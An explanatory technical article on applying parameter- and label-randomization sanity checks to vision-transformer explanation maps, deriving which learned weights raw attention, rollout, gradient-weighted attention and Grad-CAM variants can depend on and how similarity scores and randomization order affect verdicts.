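# Randomization sanity checks for vision-transformer attention maps and relevance explanations

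## What is a randomization check, and what does it test in a vision transformer?

A randomization check tests methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. The tester computes an explanation of a trained network's prediction, then replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, or retrains the network on scrambled labels, and computes the explanation again. An explanation that hardly changes cannot have depended much on what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) developed both tests for image classifiers, and researchers still use them.

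Explanation maps are heatmaps that score each pixel or patch of an image by its importance to a prediction. If a network labels a photograph "junco" and the heatmap highlights the bird, that doesn't prove the network used the bird to make its prediction. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no training data or classifier. It highlights the bird because the bird has edges, and a viewer who already knows the right answer can mistake the outline for evidence of how the network made its prediction.

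Vision transformers (ViTs) make the temptation stronger because they compute attention weights when classifying an image, and these weights look like importance scores even before anyone applies an explanation method.

### From patches to a class score

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the standard ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). With patches 16 pixels wide, the model cuts a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, called its token. The model then puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image. Finally, the model adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens to keep information about where each patch was in the image.

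The tokens now pass through a stack of blocks (12 in the Base version, which has 86 million weights). The blocks share one design, but each has its own weights. The first half of a block is self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Learned matrices produce three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. A softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers with a sum of one, converts all the matches for a given query into attention weights. The output for that token is the weighted average of all the values. In symbols,

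A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. For the image above, A is a table of 197 × 197 weights in which every row sums to one. The class token's row holds one weight for itself and 196 for the patches. Put those 196 back on the 14 × 14 grid and they form a heatmap.

A block runs this operation several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own query, key and value matrices. The Base version has 12 heads with vectors of length 64. The block joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the incoming tokens. This addition, called the residual connection, lets each token keep its old content while receiving an update. The second half of the block is an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, and the block adds its output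 to the tokens as well. A normalization step precedes each half.

After the last block, the model uses only the class token. The classifier head, a single linear layer in a fine-tuned model, turns the class token's final vector into one score (logit) per class, and the highest score is the prediction. A patch can therefore influence the prediction only through information the class token has taken from it, directly or through other patches. This is the best argument for treating the class token's attention weights as an explanation. An obvious objection is that the weights set only the proportions in which the values are mixed. Other parts of the network determine what the values contain and how the MLPs and the head process the mixture.

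Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *ViT-5* that the core of the ViT has stayed largely unchanged since 2020, even in recent vision-language models. Their version adds, among other things, register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. They report cleaner attention maps with fewer background artifacts, but the edge detector example already showed that a map's appearance is not reliable evidence that it explains the model. Other designs differ more from the original ViT. The small medical classifier in *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) has no class token and averages over the patches instead, so it has no class-token row to plot.

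Researchers make explanation maps from a vision transformer in four main ways. Raw attention is the class token's attention to the patches in one block, usually the last, averaged over heads. Attention rollout averages each block's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it for language models. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a class score with respect to that weight, either in one block or combined over blocks, as in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs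 of each layer by fixed rules. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adapted it to transformers.

### The two tests

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's explanation map with the map the same method produces for the same image after some or all of the weights are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in three forms. Complete randomization resets every weight at once. Cascading randomization resets the layers one by one from output to input, leaving each reset layer random and producing a new map after every step. An appendix figure also shows the reverse order. The third form resets a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all others, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.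 In a ViT, the top-down cascade would begin at the classifier head, continue through the blocks from last to first, and end at the matrix that turns patches into tokens.

For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂), so a gradient map shows the weights and changes when they change. An edge detector's output depends only on x, so changing the weights has no effect on it. Most methods people use fall between these two extremes in how sensitive they are to the weights.

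The label randomization test checks, more specifically, whether an explanation depends on the relationship between images and their labels. The tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a seven may be labeled "two", and trains a second network of the same architecture on them. The shuffled labels follow no rule, but a large network can memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network past 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, though it did no better than chance on test images. They then compared its explanation maps with those of the network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They give the example of CT scans. If someone assigns diagnoses to the scans at random and the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

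The memorizing network is trained, so its weights are far from random. A map could therefore pass the first test by changing strongly when the weights are replaced with noise, yet fail the second by looking the same for a network that learned the true labels and one that memorized random labels. The second test also takes more compute because it needs an extra training run, and the 2018 paper applied it only to MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, respectively.

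### Measuring how much a map has changed

Comparing two heatmaps by eye would bring back the problem the tests should solve, so Adebayo and colleagues also computed four similarity scores.

Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels and ignores the size of the scores. One version uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values. This choice matters for methods that give negative scores to evidence against a class. Suppose four pixels score 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, and the first two signs flip after randomization. The rank correlation is then 1 with absolute values and −0.8 with signed scores. Over thousands of pixels with random flips, the signed version would be near zero while the absolute version stayed at 1.

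The third score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local structure of two images window by window. The fourth is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which tally the edge directions in each cell of a map. Both scores respond to shapes and outlines. The 2018 paper used them only for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the structure of digits on a black background is too artificial.

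To measure how unrelated maps score, the same researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero. Those averages cover many pixels and images, but a ViT's map is much coarser, so the score for a single image can be further from zero by chance. For two unrelated rankings of 196 patches, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and more if neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores.

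Another difference is that raw attention and rollout maps have no negative scores, because a softmax never outputs a negative number. Rank correlations computed with and without absolute values are therefore identical, so a check on these maps can't use the contrast between signed and unsigned scores that was so informative in 2018.

### What happened in 2018

The researchers mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, and an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays.

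Two methods did well because their maps changed substantially under both tests. One was the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The other was Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradients of the class score and adds them up. But Grad-CAM did not do well on every measure, since its SSIM curve for Inception v3 is at the top of the plot with the curves of the methods that failed.

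Those were Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For one of the bone-age X-rays, the maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist would have learned nothing from either about how the model estimates age. Under label randomization, the maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

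Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class. A random filter that responds to an image patch must be slightly aligned with it. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond and only the positive signals in the backward pass, so it adds up many vectors that are each slightly aligned with the patch, and their sum resembles it. The plain gradient adds the same vectors with random signs, so they cancel out and leave noise.

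The results for Integrated Gradients depended on the metric. This method multiplies the difference between the input and a baseline, such as a black image, by the average gradient along the straight line between them. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, the outline of a junco was still recognizable in the map, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG score all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as it did for the plain gradient. The simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input showed the same pattern.

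Multiplying by the input explains this. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero regardless of the gradient. Where a pixel is bright, even a random gradient tends to give a large positive or negative score. Random weights therefore scramble the signs of the scores, but the map still shows the shape in the image. On MNIST, where the backgrounds are black, the digit remained plainly visible even in maps from the network trained on random labels.

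Whether that counts as a pass depends on whether the user cares about signs. Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists Integrated Gradients as passing both tests and cites the 2018 paper for it. That verdict is too favorable for anyone who uses the absolute values of the maps.

### Why the results do not carry over to vision transformers

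Every network in these experiments was convolutional or fully connected. The ViT paper appeared two years later, and the 2018 results do not show how an attention map would perform. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients work on any network that has gradients, so a researcher can apply them to a ViT unchanged. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation do not work on a ViT in their original form.

Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of a last convolutional layer, which a standard ViT lacks. The usual substitute, a baseline in Chefer and colleagues' 2021 comparison, applies the same procedure to the attention weights of the last block. It is also called Grad-CAM, but the version that passed the randomization check in 2018 used feature maps. Guided Backpropagation modifies the backward pass at ReLUs, whereas the MLPs in a ViT use GELU, a smoother function that can output negative values.

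The theory behind the failures also depends on convolution. Nie and colleagues' result relies on small local filters. With filters of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to recover the image closely, and the bound on the number of filters grows in proportion to their size. A ViT's first layer works on patches of 768 numbers, and the self-attention after it can connect any patch to any other.

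Adebayo and colleagues' second argument, about edges, has the same limit. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at edges, so they show up in the gradient map even if the filter is random. The argument requires a filter that slides over the image in small steps, but a standard ViT's first layer processes each patch separately, with no overlap.

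Only the argument about multiplying by the input is plain arithmetic, and it holds for any architecture. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so on a ViT it should keep some of the image's shape after randomization. Attention maps are not multiplied by the input, so if they keep their shape when the weights are randomized, there must be another cause, such as the position vectors or the similarity between patches.

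Experiments on ViTs seldom follow the 2018 procedure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a test on pretrained ViTs that resets ten randomly selected layers, uses a single batch of 32 pet photographs, and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after the reset. This score would treat a map whose signs had all reversed as unchanged. Angelakis ran 168 parameter checks on the design without a class token.

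### What a failure rules out and what a pass leaves open

The tests are based on invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave an explanation the same. Every explanation method has some. If a task depends on something to which a method is invariant, the method cannot help with that task, and Adebayo and colleagues hold that one can then safely reject it. Their standard example is debugging. A developer who wants to know whether a network has learned an unwanted behavior needs an explanation that depends on the weights, because the weights are where that behavior would be encoded. A map that is the same for any weights cannot show whether the network has learned it.

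The rejection therefore depends on what the map is used for. An insensitive map may still reflect the architecture, which has structure before any training, and someone who cares only about that structure could still use the map, just as they could use an edge detector to find edges.

Passing both tests does not show that a method explains what a network has learned. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and overlay the resulting noise on the image. Any change to any weight would produce a completely different picture, so the method would pass both tests with the best possible scores while explaining nothing. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation of what a network has learned, and Sarpong and Commey classify both tests in those terms.

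Even a negative result needs careful interpretation, because similarity comes in degrees and the 2018 paper sets no threshold for "unchanged". The usual order of randomization has also drawn criticism, most directly in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Because of this criticism, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which applies the test to a convolutional network, treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

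*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the comparison stricter by treating it as a statistical test, with the randomized network as the null hypothesis. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with the same architecture and random weights, and reports a finding only if the trained network's result stands out from the copies' results. Resetting a single block or using a half-trained checkpoint tests a different null hypothesis. The paper's title refers to a standard brain-scan analysis that once found responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon, and the paper calls correcting for such artifacts a low bar. To learn whether the network relied on the highlighted patches, a researcher needs a different test, such as deleting those patches and measuring how far the class score falls.

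## Which learned weights can each attention-based map depend on?

The model computes each attention matrix partway through the forward pass, so the matrix depends only on the weights used up to that point. For raw attention and rollout, part of a randomization check's result is therefore known in advance, because randomizing weights used only after the last attention matrix in the map cannot change the map. The dependencies below follow from the formulas, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly a real ViT's map reacts.

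Take a ViT with 12 blocks and count them from the input, so that block 12 is the last. If X holds the tokens that enter a block and A is its attention matrix, the block computes

Y = X + AVW

X′ = Y + MLP(Y)

Here V holds the values, and W is the output projection, the learned matrix applied after the heads. The formulas show a single head and leave out the normalization steps.

### Raw attention

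For the last block, the raw attention map is

raw(j) = mean over heads of A₁₂[class, j],

where j runs over the patches. To compute A₁₂, the model needs the patch embedding, the position vectors, everything in blocks 1 to 11, and the query and key matrices of block 12. It doesn't need block 12's values, output projection or MLP, or the classifier head, because all of these come after the softmax or bypass it. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the map exactly as it was. In ViT-Base with 1,000 classes, they hold about 6.7 million of the 86 million weights. That is only 8%, but it includes the head, the one part of the network with separate weights for each class.

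Raw attention maps don't depend on the classification head. If someone trains two classification heads on the same frozen network, one to name the bird in a photograph and one to name the habitat, the raw attention maps for the two classifiers are identical for every photograph. For the same reason, the map is the same whichever class the user wants explained.

Testers can use this to check their own code. The first step of a top-down cascade resets only the head, so the maps before and after it must be identical. If they differ, something else has changed, such as dropout being left on. Testers who reset block 12 piece by piece should also see no change until they randomize the queries or keys.

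A few weights affect neither the map nor the prediction. Many ViTs add a learned bias vector to every key, which shifts all the attention scores for a given query by the same amount. The softmax cancels this shift, so randomizing the key biases changes nothing, and an unchanged map is the correct result.

The weights that a raw attention map can depend on vary with the block it is taken from. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) uses raw attention from the first layer because Chefer and colleagues had found it more faithful than attention in deeper layers. Such a map doesn't depend on any weights in the 11 later blocks. It can reflect how patches relate to each other only through the softmax's normalization. The class token enters block 1 as the same vector for every image, so its query there is always the same, and each patch's key depends only on that patch's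 pixels and position. Within a head, the ranking of the patches therefore comes from applying one fixed filter to each patch separately. In a top-down cascade, this map would not change until the test reached block 1.

Confusion over block numbering may explain this choice. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues counted blocks from the output, so their "block 1", from which they took raw attention, is the last one. They also restricted their own method, which combines gradients with relevance propagation, to a single block. In a segmentation test, it reached a pixel accuracy of 78.3% with the block nearest the output and 60.3% with a block near the input.

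### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema derived rollout from the residual connection. If one ignores the MLP and treats the attention output as a plain weighted average of the tokens, a block turns X into X + AX = (I + A)X. Halving I + A makes every row sum to one again. Each block therefore contributes

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I,

with A averaged over heads, and rollout is the product

R = Â₁₂Â₁₁ ··· Â₁.

The map is the class token's row of R, without the class token's own entry. Each patch's value is a sum over all paths from that patch to the class token, with one step per block, where each path contributes the product of the matrix entries along it. Attention flow, the other method in the same paper, treats the matrix entries as capacities in a network and computes the maximum flow through it. Because it uses the same matrices, it depends on the same learned weights.

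Some papers use I + A without the halving, including those by Chefer and colleagues and by Jo, Jang and Park (2026), *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*. Because the rows of A sum to one, this only multiplies the 12-block product by 2¹² = 4,096, so the patch ranking, rank correlation and top-10% overlap stay the same. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *SkipPLUS* that some methods drop the identity term. Dropping it can change the ranking.

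Rollout also requires every block to work on the same set of tokens, so it is undefined for designs such as Swin, which computes attention within local windows and merges patches between stages. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) could apply rollout to only one of their seven transformer variants, the standard ViT-B/16.

Rollout combines 12 attention matrices and raw attention uses only the last, A₁₂, but both maps depend on the same weights. This is because A₁₂ already depends on every weight that affects the earlier matrices. Neither map depends on block 12's values, output projection or MLP, or on the head. Jo and colleagues compared maps for the predicted class with maps for the strongest competing class. Rollout's sensitivity to the class was 0.000 on four sizes of ViT, as it must be, because its formula does not include the class.

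Attention rollout can depend on weights that its formula omits. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) notes that the formula leaves out values, output projections, normalization and MLPs. In the earlier blocks, these still affect the map because they shape the tokens from which later blocks compute their attention. For example, randomizing the MLP in block 5 changes A₆ through A₁₂, and therefore the rollout map.

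Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, call rollout a native readout, meaning that it is built from the matrices the model itself uses to move information. They acknowledge that the model never multiplies these matrices together. The derivation also shows that the readout ends at the last softmax, before the model makes its decision.

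### How a cascade affects rollout

Suppose a top-down cascade has randomized the head, which changes nothing, and the top k blocks. The lower blocks still have their trained weights and receive the same tokens as before, so their attention matrices are untouched. Call their product R₁₂₋ₖ. The new rollout is

R′ = Â′₁₂ ··· Â′₁₃₋ₖ R₁₂₋ₖ,

where a prime marks a random block. Half of every random factor is the identity matrix. When one multiplies the factors out, the term that takes the identity from all of them is 0.5ᵏI. The remaining terms have no negative entries, and their rows sum to 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Therefore

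R′ = 0.5ᵏR₁₂₋ₖ + (1 − 0.5ᵏ)S′R₁₂₋ₖ,

where S′ is a matrix whose rows sum to one. The original rollout has the same form, with a different matrix S that comes from the trained attention. The term 0.5ᵏR₁₂₋ₖ is thus exactly the same in both. It makes up half of the class token's row after one random block, a quarter after two, an eighth after three and 1.6% after six. After all 12, it is a multiple of the identity matrix. The class token's row of that matrix is zero for every patch, so the shared term has vanished from the visible map.

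The shared term exists because rollout assigns half of every block to the residual connection. In a real ViT, the residual connection's share depends on how large the attention output is relative to the token it is added to. Rollout without the identity term does not guarantee this overlap.

Rollout can also stay similar because of the other term. Each row of S′R₁₂₋ₖ is a weighted average of the rows of R₁₂₋ₖ, which come from blocks that have not been randomized. The random blocks determine only the weights, so if the rows are nearly alike, randomization hardly changes the average. For example, if the lower blocks produced only the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), the first entry of each average would stay between 0.5 and 0.6 whatever the random upper blocks were.

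Biccari and colleagues measure how alike the rows are with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two of them have no overlap at all. In the small example it is 0.1. A standard property of κ then limits how much of the class token's row the random blocks can move from some tokens to others:

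share moved ≤ (1 − 0.5ᵏ) κ(R₁₂₋ₖ).

How small κ gets depends on the attention. Biccari and colleagues show that for a single factor 0.5A + 0.5I with n tokens, κ is at least (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)). For the 197 tokens of a standard ViT this is 0.497, so one block can shrink the differences between rows by about half at most. Depth alone doesn't guarantee that κ approaches zero. If patches attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours, for example, the rows can stay different through many blocks.

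In their experiments κ did fall quickly, from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0029 with nine and 0.0000015 with 20. The models estimated a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token for each, so they were not ViTs. The researchers computed κ for rollouts averaged over the test set, which can make it smaller than it is for a typical single input. If the first nine blocks of a ViT reached 0.0029, randomizing the top three blocks could move at most about 0.25% of the class token's row.

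A small κ would also undermine the usual reading of the map. If all rows are nearly the same, the class token's row looks like any patch's row, so the map isn't specific to the token the classifier uses.

When a cascade reaches the bottom, these guarantees no longer hold and rollout can change. In the age models, completely random networks spread rollout almost evenly over the variables. Their average row differed from a uniform one by a total of 0.018, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for trained networks. The maximum possible difference is almost 2.

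Raw attention has no identity term, so it loses its guaranteed overlap as soon as block 12's queries and keys are random. Some structure can still survive, because any given query and key matrices assign nearly identical attention to patches with nearly identical tokens. Even a random block 12 may therefore give patches of clear sky similar scores that differ from those of a bird.

Unlike top-down randomization, bottom-up randomization changes attention matrices at its first step. Replacing the weights of block 1 changes the tokens that enter block 2, which changes A₂ to A₁₂ even though the later blocks keep their trained query and key matrices. A₁ also changes if the reset includes block 1's query and key matrices. The later attention matrices may still be recognizable, because the residual connection carries the trained patch embeddings and position vectors past block 1, and later blocks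 can still respond to them.

### Gradient-weighted attention in one block

Gradients supply what the attention matrices lack. Write y for the logit of the class to explain and G for the gradient of y with respect to the attention weights. For one block, the map is

map(j) = mean over heads of (G[class, j] × A[class, j])⁺,

where the plus sign means that negative products become zero. In block 12, the chain rule shows what G contains. A head adds the sum of A[class, j]vⱼW over all tokens j to the class token, where vⱼ is the value of token j and W is the part of the output projection that belongs to this head. It follows that

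G[class, j] = g · (vⱼW),

where g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the class token's attention output. The vector vⱼW brings in the values and the output projection. The vector g runs back from the classifier head through the final normalization and the MLP. Together they cover all the weight groups that raw attention leaves out. The product of G and A is a first-order estimate of how much patch j raises or lowers the logit through this head.

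For example, the class token in one attention head might give attention 0.5 to one patch, 0.3 to another and 0.2 to itself, with gradients of +1 and −2 for the two patches. The products of attention and gradient are 0.5 and −0.6, and the map keeps only positive values, so it is (0.5, 0). Reversing the sign of the classifier head's weights for this class leaves the attention unchanged, because nothing before the classifier head changes, but the gradients become −1 and +2. The products are then −0.5 and 0.6, so the map becomes (0, 0.6) and highlights the other patch.

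Setting negative products to zero also affects whether a similarity score detects this change. Without that step, the maps would be (0.5, −0.6) and (−0.5, 0.6), and a score based on absolute values would show no difference. With it, the sign reversal becomes a change in ranking, which any of the scores can detect.

Randomizing the classifier head changes G but not A, so the maps before and after use the same attention weights. A patch that gets almost no attention from any head will usually score near zero with a random classifier too. If the random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average map over many random classifiers is raw attention, with each head's weight for a patch multiplied by half the typical size of the corresponding gradient. A gradient-weighted map can therefore retain some similarity to the original after the classifier head is randomized. The same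 thing happens when a method multiplies a gradient by the input image, with pixels in place of attention.

The weights a map can depend on also vary with the output it starts from. The gradient of a class's logit uses only the head's weights for that class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) also starts from the class's softmax probability, which depends on the head's weights for every class. In either case, a tester should keep the class fixed. A random head will usually predict a different class, and a map for the new prediction would differ partly for that reason.

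A gradient-weighted map can change even when the model's predictions don't, so a large change in the map doesn't prove that the network computes a different function. Because each row of A sums to one, a bias vector in the values adds the same vector to every token's attention output. Moving that contribution into the bias of the output projection leaves the network's function unchanged. But the gradient G includes the value bias and not the output bias, so the move shifts G by the same constant for every patch. If that constant were 2.5 in the two-patch example, the gradients would be 3.5 and 0.5, and the map would go from (0.5, 0) to (1.75, 0.15).

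### Gradient-weighted rollout

The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues combines the gradient-weighted matrices of all blocks. For each block it computes

Ā = mean over heads of (G × A)⁺,

multiplying entry by entry, and then updates a matrix R that starts as the identity:

R ← R + ĀR.

After 12 blocks, R = (I + Ā₁₂) ··· (I + Ā₁), and the map is again the class token's row of R. Their 2020 method has the same form but uses LRP relevance scores in place of the attention weights.

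Each Ā depends on the whole network, on the earlier weights through A and on the later ones through G. Resetting the classifier head can therefore change every block's contribution. During a top-down cascade, the attention weights in blocks below the reset layers stay the same, as they do for ordinary rollout, but the gradients that multiply them change.

The rows of Ā don't sum to one, so the size of the gradients matters. Multiplying out the product gives the identity, plus the sum of all 12 matrices Ā, plus products of two or more of them. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients usually make the entries of Ā small. When they do, the products are smaller still, and the map is close to the sum of the class-token rows of the 12 matrices.

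This makes the map sensitive to the scale of the weights. Multiplying the classifier head's weights and biases by ten doesn't change which classes the model predicts, but the sum grows tenfold and the products of two matrices grow a hundredfold, so the ranking of the patches can change. A map from a single block would become ten times brighter but keep the same ranking.

Small differences between versions matter here too. Eriksson and colleagues try the method with and without setting negative products to zero. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) keeps the negative products, adds the identity and combines the heads only after multiplying across blocks. If a version neither added the identity nor removed negative products, reversing the sign of the classifier head would flip the sign of all 12 factors. These sign changes would cancel, leaving the map unchanged.

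A map can also depend on the classification head in principle but barely change with it in practice. GMAR, another method in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, uses gradients to weight the attention heads but is otherwise ordinary rollout. Its class sensitivity was also 0.000 after rounding.

### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

From a table F with one row per position and one column per channel, Grad-CAM computes a weight αₖ for each channel and then the map:

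αₖ = mean over j of ∂y/∂F[j, k]

map(j) = (sum over k of αₖF[j, k])⁺

A ViT lacks the convolutional feature maps that normally serve as F, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in each block: the tokens after the first normalization, the attention weights, the outputs of the attention heads, the tokens after the second normalization, the MLP's output and the block's output. The channel weights can come from the class token's gradient or from the average over patches. A 12-block ViT therefore has 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps.

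Most papers don't explain which one they show. Of the 175 papers Wall and colleagues examined, 101 cited only work on Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their use of Grad-CAM on a ViT or cited earlier work that explicitly applied it to one. A randomization result for "Grad-CAM on a ViT" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper shows, because F depends only on the weights before it, while the channel weights can depend on the entire network.

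Chefer and colleagues use the attention weights of the last block and treat each attention head as a channel. The classifier head then affects the map only through one number per attention head, or 12 numbers in ViT-Base. Randomizing the classifier head can change these numbers, but the map is still a weighted sum of the same 12 attention maps, with negative totals set to zero.

The two-patch example has one attention head, and its weight is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. Multiplying the attention by −0.5 gives two negative numbers, so the map is blank. Reversing the classifier's sign gives a weight of +0.5 and a map of (0.25, 0.15), which ranks the patches as raw attention does. This version of Grad-CAM never highlights the second patch more than the first, although the gradient-weighted map did after the same reversal.

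Other versions use the patch tokens. Nishankar and colleagues take them from the final block and average the gradients over the patches. This works only if F comes from before the last self-attention step, because after it the patches can no longer influence the class token. The logit's gradient with respect to them is then exactly zero, and so is every channel weight. Chefer and colleagues described this problem in 2020, and it made some of Wall and colleagues' final-layer maps nearly blank. A rank correlation is undefined for a map that is zero everywhere.

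Taking the tokens from before the last self-attention step, for example after the first normalization, avoids a blank map because these tokens still affect the class token through the keys and values. Weighting the channels by the class token's gradient also avoids a blank map, but if F is the last block's output, the map then shows patch tokens that the classifier never uses.

Some researchers choose an earlier block. *LeGrad* (2024) applies Grad-CAM to layer 8 of ViT-B/16 because that worked best, and Eriksson and colleagues use the output of a late attention layer, with layers 8 and 10 in their examples. Until a top-down cascade reached layer 8, the features from that layer would stay the same, and only the weights Grad-CAM uses to combine them would change.

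### Dependence by weight group

The table's entries are derived from the formulas, not measured. "No" means the map stays exactly the same whatever the new weights are, and "Yes" means it can change, by a little or a lot. The table applies to a trained network in which a tester replaces some weights. The label randomization test instead retrains the whole network, so the labels can affect even raw attention, through the weights before the last softmax.

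| Map | Classifier head | Last block's values, output projection and MLP | Last block's queries and keys | Earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raw attention, first block | No | No | No | Only the first block's initial normalization, queries and keys |
| Attention rollout | No | No | Yes, through one of the 12 factors | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last block | Yes, through the gradient | Yes, through the gradient | Yes | Yes |
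| Gradient-weighted rollout | Yes, through the gradients in all blocks | Yes, through the gradients in all blocks | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on the last block's attention weights | Yes, through one number per attention head | Yes, through one number per attention head | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens after the last block's first normalization | Yes, through the channel weights | Yes, through the channel weights | Yes, through the channel weights | Yes |
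| Grad-CAM on the last block's output, with gradients averaged over patches | No, always blank | No, always blank | No, always blank | No, always blank |

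## How do the order of randomization, the initialization and the similarity score change the verdict?

A map's formula determines whether the map can change when a tester randomizes a given set of weights. The measured change also depends on which layers the tester randomizes first, the distribution of the new weights, and the score used to compare the maps.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) contains a small example of how the similarity score affects the result. The paper introduces HiT, a transformer designed to explain its predictions patch by patch, and randomizes it from the output down. The maps from before and after randomization were more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, than by rank correlation, which uses only their order. A few patches with extreme scores can produce such a difference. Suppose one of 196 patches scores 10 both before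 and after randomization, while the other 195 get new, unrelated scores around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.67 and the rank correlation about 0.02.

### Randomization and occlusion rank methods differently

The most detailed criticism of the test is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues. They ran two tests on the same explanation methods, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The first was the top-down randomization test, scored with SSIM. In the second, an occlusion test, they replaced the 30 image regions with the highest scores in a map with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the class score fell. The class score should fall quickly if the network relies on those regions.

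The two tests gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did poorly in the randomization test, while the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did well. In the occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat those three methods.

This doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates images unlike those the network was trained on, and that a different replacement would give different results. Blurring also removes edges, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges even in a random network, so it could do well at occlusion partly because it finds the places where blurring destroys the most detail. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control. Several members of the group had also developed LRP, one of the methods that scored badly on the randomization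 test. Readers can check their arguments about the randomization test without relying on the occlusion results.

### What survives a top-down cascade

When only the upper layers are randomized, the network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers with their trained weights and g is the random upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the image, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A good explanation should then give that part a low score both before and after randomization, so the two maps should share some structure.

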